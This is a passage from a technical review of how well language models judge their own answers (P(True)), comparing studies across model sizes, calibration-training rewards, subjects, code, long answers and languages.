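The smaller GPT-OSS model beat the larger one on all four tests, and the smallest of the five models had the highest average. But every model judged its own samples, and a stronger model's average leaves out the problems it always solves.

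Subtler mistakes cannot fully explain the larger GPT-OSS model's low scores, because another method could detect many of them. Iwase and colleagues cut off the last quarter of each response, had the model write a new ending and checked whether the new ending reached the same answer. It did so more often when the original answer was correct. For GPT-OSS-120B, this test had an average within-question AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for P(True).

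Other confidence scores can improve with size. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), the AUROCs of four scores generally rose with model size across reasoning models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The clearest trend, from 0.77 for Qwen3-4B to 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B, was for a score based on how often a model hedges or checks itself in its written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that classifiers trained on internal activations also worked better for larger models. These studies suggest that larger models can carry more information about correctness even when their verdicts do not reflect it, though neither study tests P(True).

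### Training models to report confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to admit doubt, since a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not:

```
reward = c − (q − c)²
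```

If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the average reward is highest when the stated probability *q* equals *p*, and that maximum is *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's true probability. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) discusses a method that rewards a low area under the risk–coverage curve, which encourages a model to separate right answers from wrong ones but not necessarily to give accurate probabilities. Neither this reward nor one for accurate probabilities guarantees better ranking among answers to the same question, because a model can earn much of either reward by learning which questions are hard.

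Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to say whether they know the answer to a trivia question. The model answered the question in one prompt and said "Yes" or "No" in another. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, scored each copy, and moved the model toward the copies that scored best. A copy got one point for a correct answer and one point if its "Yes" or "No" matched whether the answer was correct. Without the point for correct answers, a model could get a perfect score by always answering wrongly and saying "No".

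The measure was another version of d′, which compares how often a model says "Yes" when its answer is correct and when it is incorrect. A d′ of zero means the two rates are equal, so the replies give no information about correctness. The last two columns show d′ converted to AUROC under the standard assumption that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers.

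| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Implied AUROC before | Implied AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Larger Qwen models were better at this before training, but size made almost no difference afterwards. The trained 3-billion-parameter model also did slightly better than GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), and much better than Gemini 3 Flash (0.68), although those three models, which had no such training, answered far more of the questions correctly. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore be a skill that small models can learn from a modest amount of feedback. But the "Yes" or "No" is a judgment about the question, as with P(IK), so these results do not show whether the training would help a model choose between two of its own answers.

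### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use one model family, with several sizes trained on the same data and a copy saved after each stage of post-training. Every copy would score the same set of answers, drawn from a range of models and including several right and several wrong answers to each question. Researchers would compare within-question discrimination across the copies. Because every copy scores the same answers, a difference between two sizes would have to come from judging. Each copy would also score its own answers, to measure separately how much harder its own mistakes are to detect.

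Each existing study has part of this design. Kadavath and colleagues had every size of one model family judge the same samples, but they pooled the questions. Song and colleagues held the answers fixed and measured the gain within each question, but they mainly used base models released by 2024. Iwase and colleagues tested recent reasoning models within questions, but only on each model's own answers.

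The largest current models are mostly missing from this evidence because their developers do not provide the token probabilities that P(True) requires, so GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash appear only in the yes-or-no results of Park and colleagues. Sampling several verdicts and counting them is a possible substitute, but it poorly separates answers the model is confident about. Even with 20 verdicts, an answer with a P(True) of 0.99 has an 82% chance of getting "True" every time and one with 0.999 has a 98% chance, so the two usually tie.

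## How discrimination varies with subject, task and language

A model's wrong answer can come from a slip or from a false belief. If a model that usually multiplies correctly writes that 17 × 24 is 398, it has a good chance of catching the slip on a second look and correcting the answer to 408. If it names Mercury as the hottest planet instead of Venus, it may have learned the mistake from the writing of the many people who assume that the planet closest to the Sun must be the hottest. Asking the model whether its answer is correct then brings up the same belief that produced it.

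AUROC depends on the mix of slips and false beliefs among the wrong answers, just as it depends on the mix of blatant and subtle mistakes. A test on which most wrong answers are slips should therefore give a higher AUROC than one built around false beliefs. AUROC can even fall below 0.5 if the model tends to rate popular myths as more likely to be correct than the facts.

Sampling again helps to distinguish slips from false beliefs, because slips tend to vary between samples and false beliefs tend to recur. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people each drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI models. On 28% of the graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a wrong answer for everyone who tested it. When GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, about twice the rate expected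 by chance.

But a model can repeat a mistake for reasons other than a false belief. When the options were shuffled on 48 of the science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content every time on only 56% of them, so some of the agreement among its sampled answers came from the position of an option. The answer key may also be wrong for a few questions.

### Science questions and common misconceptions

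In May 2026, Phalod compared P(True) on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge and the common misconceptions of TruthfulQA, along with two baselines that need no second pass. One baseline averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each listed option, which normalizes for length, and the other adds them up. Each baseline then converts its results into probabilities for the options and uses the highest as the confidence score. These are the AUROCs.

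| Model | ARC: P(True) | ARC: average | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.578 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.562 | 0.503 |

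On the science questions, P(True) separated correct from wrong answers far better than the length-normalized baseline did for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. On the misconception questions, it was clearly better only for Qwen-7B. TinyLlama's P(True) was higher for the wrong answer in almost two-thirds of pairs, which is worse than chance.

The unnormalized sum is a much stronger baseline than the average. It beat P(True) for all five models on TruthfulQA, though P(True) kept its lead on ARC for Phi-2 and the Qwen models. When Qwen-7B abstained often enough to keep its error rate to at most 10%, it could answer 46% of ARC questions using P(True), 33% using the sum and 1% using the average. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 12% using the sum and less than 1% using P(True) or the average. The comparison is not exact, because P(True) always scores the answer selected by the average, and the sum sometimes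 selects a different one.

Phalod also tried a second verification prompt, which presented the task as auditing an answer. On ARC, this changed AUROC by less than 0.01 for Phi-2 and the Qwen models, and by at most 0.026 for any model. On TruthfulQA, it raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from below the length-normalized baseline of 0.611, which requires no extra computation, to 0.620. Qwen-7B barely changed on either test, but two wordings are too few to show that a score is robust to rewording.

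The results fit the distinction between slips and false beliefs, but they do not test it directly. The answers came from listed options, so the models could not make slips in their working. The length-normalized average may also have picked options that a model would reject if asked about them directly, which would make the mistakes on ARC unusually easy to catch. Phalod warns that the two tests differ in several ways besides the kind of error.

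### When checking takes work

*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) found that self-evaluation works poorly on questions about tables, even though the evidence is in the prompt and many mistakes are slips, such as counting the wrong rows. The study used 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables and 836 harder ones from the TableBench test. Its main alternative to P(True) was to present the same table in four file formats and measure how often the model gave the same answer.

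| Model | Wikipedia: P(True) | Wikipedia: format agreement | TableBench: P(True) | TableBench: format agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 0.78 | 0.77 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

Format agreement had a higher AUROC than P(True) in all seven cases where Voss measured both. Gemini's P(True) was worse than chance on TableBench, but the confidence Gemini wrote next to its answers had an AUROC of 0.76, so the problem may lie in how the P(True) score was obtained. The confidence interval for Gemini's P(True) was less than half as wide as the other models', which would happen if most of Gemini's answers had the same score.

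Self-evaluation probably works poorly on tables because a short verdict leaves the model no room to recount the rows, and it can't catch a mistake without redoing enough of the work to notice it. Judging whether a conclusion follows from a few premises takes less work, and in the experiment by Villuri and colleagues the output probabilities ranked such conclusions with an AUROC of up to 0.98. Measuring agreement across formats avoids the problem because the model answers the question again each time and is unlikely to repeat the same mistake.

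Results on arithmetic give some support for this explanation. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) had models answer school mathematics problems without showing any working. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.37 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.64 for Qwen3-4B. A better test would compare an immediate verdict with one given after the model has redone the calculation.

Evidence on harder problems is thin. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the rank correlation ρ between GPT-4.1-mini's P(True) and correctness was 0.12 on 50 competition mathematics problems, compared with 0.19 on the 50 graduate-level science questions. If few scores are tied, we can convert these to AUROC using the share of correct answers, *a*:

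```
AUROC ≈ 0.5 + ρ / sqrt(12 × a × (1 − a))
```

Assuming half the science answers were correct, the AUROC of P(True) was about 0.61, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.44 to 0.76. Few of the mathematics answers were correct, and assuming 10% were, the AUROC was about 0.62. We can't tell from these figures whether P(True) works better in one subject than in the other.

### Computer code

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested P(True) on 1,711 programming problems. Two GPT-4o models and three Gemini 2.5 models wrote programs in Python, Java and SQL. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed every test, and an SQL query if its output matched the reference solution's. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models.

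| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Sequence probability, normalized by length | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Certainty at the least certain token | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Share of ten samples judged to do the same thing | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

P(True) clearly beat sequence probability in Python and SQL, but not in Java. Much of its advantage disappears when the baseline is instead the model's certainty about its least certain token, which also requires no second pass. This makes sense for code because one wrong token can break a program, and averaging over hundreds of tokens hides that token's low certainty.

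Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Python does best because models have seen more of it, and that the standard boilerplate in Java programs makes samples too similar. But the Python problems came from programming contests and covered a wide range of difficulty, while the Java problems were basic tasks. That wider range could raise the pooled AUROC for Python even if the models judged both languages equally well. Giving the models the same problems in every language would separate the effect of the language from the effect of the problem set.

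On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, Ou and colleagues found lower AUROCs of 0.70 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.64 for Qwen3-4B. Length-normalized likelihood scored 0.64 and 0.55 on the same models. The set is small, so each figure is uncertain by 0.04 or 0.05. The Qwen models are also much smaller than the GPT and Gemini models. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025) found that small code models often labeled their own wrong programs as correct.

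Very hard problems do not necessarily give low AUROCs. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) had twelve models judge their own solutions to problems from two elite programming contests. AUROCs ranged from 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.84 for ChatGPT-4o, and o4-mini, which solved the most problems, had 0.63. Token probabilities are not available for some of the models, so the scores cannot all be P(True). The 0.84 is also uncertain, because ChatGPT-4o solved so few problems that its 1,175 attempts would include only about 16 correct programs.

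*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.84 between "P(True)" and correctness for code. Its "P(True)" is the share of a model's samples that pass the tests. This score does not measure self-evaluation, because computing it requires running the same tests that define correctness.

### Facts, guesses and long answers

Some of P(True)'s best results come from open trivia questions, which suggests that not all factual mistakes are false beliefs. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues found that P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for length-normalized likelihood and 0.76 for agreement among samples. For Qwen3-1.7B, P(True) reached only 0.65, compared with 0.71 for the likelihood score.

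Many wrong answers to trivia questions are probably guesses. A model that has never learned who won a minor tennis tournament still writes a name, but P(True) for that name can be low even when the model has no better answer. Misconception questions are harder because the wrong answer is familiar. This would explain why two tests of factual knowledge give such different results.

Trivia questions also vary widely in how well known their answers are, which raises any score pooled across questions. In tests by Wang and Stengel-Eskin, P(True) had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.83 on trivia but only 0.62 to 0.64 on the harder SimpleQA questions. The models also differed, so question difficulty may not fully explain the gap.

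Long answers are harder to judge because one verdict has to cover many claims. If an answer contains 20 independent facts, each with a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 67%. In *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) split long answers into facts and had older Llama and Vicuna models judge each one. Confidence varied widely among the facts in a single answer. On one set of open-ended questions, P(True) averaged 0.81 for whole answers and 0.70 for individual facts. On another, the two averages were almost the same.

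Yuan and colleagues measured calibration rather than discrimination, so their results don't show whether judging separate facts improves AUROC. Other evidence on long answers is not encouraging. Comparison samples helped base models less with long answers than with short ones. Müller and colleagues found that many post-trained models gave their long answers a P(True) close to 1 whether or not the answers were correct.

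### Question, answer and verdict in different languages

The question, the answer and the instructions in a self-evaluation prompt can each be in a different language. For example, a user may ask a question and get an answer in Hindi, while the software's instructions for judging the answer are in English. In October 2026, Yeom and colleagues varied the three languages separately, using English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered 960 questions from each of three tests, in every combination of question and answer language. Each model then judged every answer six times, once with the instructions in each language.

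The answer stayed the same across the six verdicts, so any change in P(True) had to come from the language of the instructions. These are the averages over all models and languages.

| Test | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.6% | 0.822 |
| LSQA, about the history, geography and culture associated with each language | 51.1% | 0.799 |
| MMMLU, academic multiple-choice questions | 52.3% | 0.691 |

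MMMLU's lower AUROC may have little to do with academic subjects. At this level of accuracy, lucky guesses on four-option questions would limit AUROC to about 0.85, and translation errors could lower it further. The researchers checked 144 MMMLU items and found major defects in 38, such as fractions that had turned into dates.

On LSQA, AUROC rose by 0.024 when the answer was in the same language as the question and by 0.028 when it was in the same language as the verdict instructions. These gains were not additive, since AUROC rose by 0.026 when all three were in the same language. Translating the instructions for the Hindi user would therefore add almost nothing, because the question and answer are already in the same language. The effects on TriviaQA were similar, but on MMMLU they were too small to be conclusive. Matching the answer's language did not improve calibration on LSQA or TriviaQA.

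The language of the instructions had little effect on average AUROC, which varied by at most 0.02. Calibration error varied by up to 0.04 and was lowest with French instructions on all three tests. Scores for individual answers could change much more. One correct French answer had a P(True) of 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. A fixed cut-off could therefore accept or reject the same answer depending on the language of the instructions.

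Only 61% of a sample of answers were in the requested language, so the experiment partly measures how well models follow that instruction. Accuracy on MMMLU questions was 3.8 points higher in English than in Hindi when an automated judge graded the answers, but 19.8 points higher when the chosen option was matched to the answer key. Since AUROC depends on which answers count as correct, a grader that is more lenient in some languages can make self-evaluation appear to differ between languages when it does not.

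### Comparing tasks

The table lists the main AUROCs. The last two rows come from the study by Iwase and colleagues, which ranked answers to the same question. "Likelihood" means sequence probability or option likelihood, normalized by length.

| Task | Models | P(True) | Baseline | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, listed options | Qwen-7B | 0.89 | Likelihood: 0.56 | Pooled |
| Misconceptions, listed options | Qwen-7B | 0.67 | Likelihood: 0.59 | Pooled |
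| Wikipedia tables | Three | 0.51–0.61 | Format agreement: 0.74–0.78 | Pooled |
| TableBench | Five | 0.42–0.77 | Format agreement: 0.78–0.85 | Pooled |
| Python contest problems | Five | 0.75–0.83 | Likelihood: 0.58–0.76 | Pooled |
| Basic Java problems | Five | 0.53–0.69 | Likelihood: 0.55–0.64 | Pooled |
| SQL queries | Five | 0.65–0.82 | Likelihood: 0.53–0.68 | Pooled |
| Trivia in English | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B | 0.65, 0.86 | Likelihood: 0.71, 0.82 | Pooled |
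| Trivia in six languages | Average of ten | 0.82 | – | Pooled |
| Graduate-level science | GPT-4.1-mini | About 0.61 | Agreement: about 0.68 | Pooled |
| Olympiad-level science | Five reasoning models | 0.47–0.62 | – | Within-question |
| Competition mathematics | Five reasoning models | 0.44–0.72 | – | Within-question |

The table does not support a firm ranking of subjects, because on several tasks the best and worst models differ by as much as the tasks do. Within questions, the five reasoning models averaged 0.55 on science and 0.57 on mathematics, so the subject made almost no difference there.

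The choice of baseline makes a more consistent difference. Results from Phalod and from Bouchard and colleagues together cover 25 combinations of model and test. P(True) had a higher AUROC than length-normalized likelihood in 18 of them. It beat the stronger scores that also need no second pass (the unnormalized sum and the certainty at the least certain token) in only 12, and tied in one.

A model may be able to recognize a wrong answer when it was only guessing or when the mistake is quick to check, but not when it believes the answer or would have to redo the work to find the mistake. The low results on misconceptions and tables fit this explanation. It is the best one available, but it has not been established, because no study in the table sorted wrong answers by cause.
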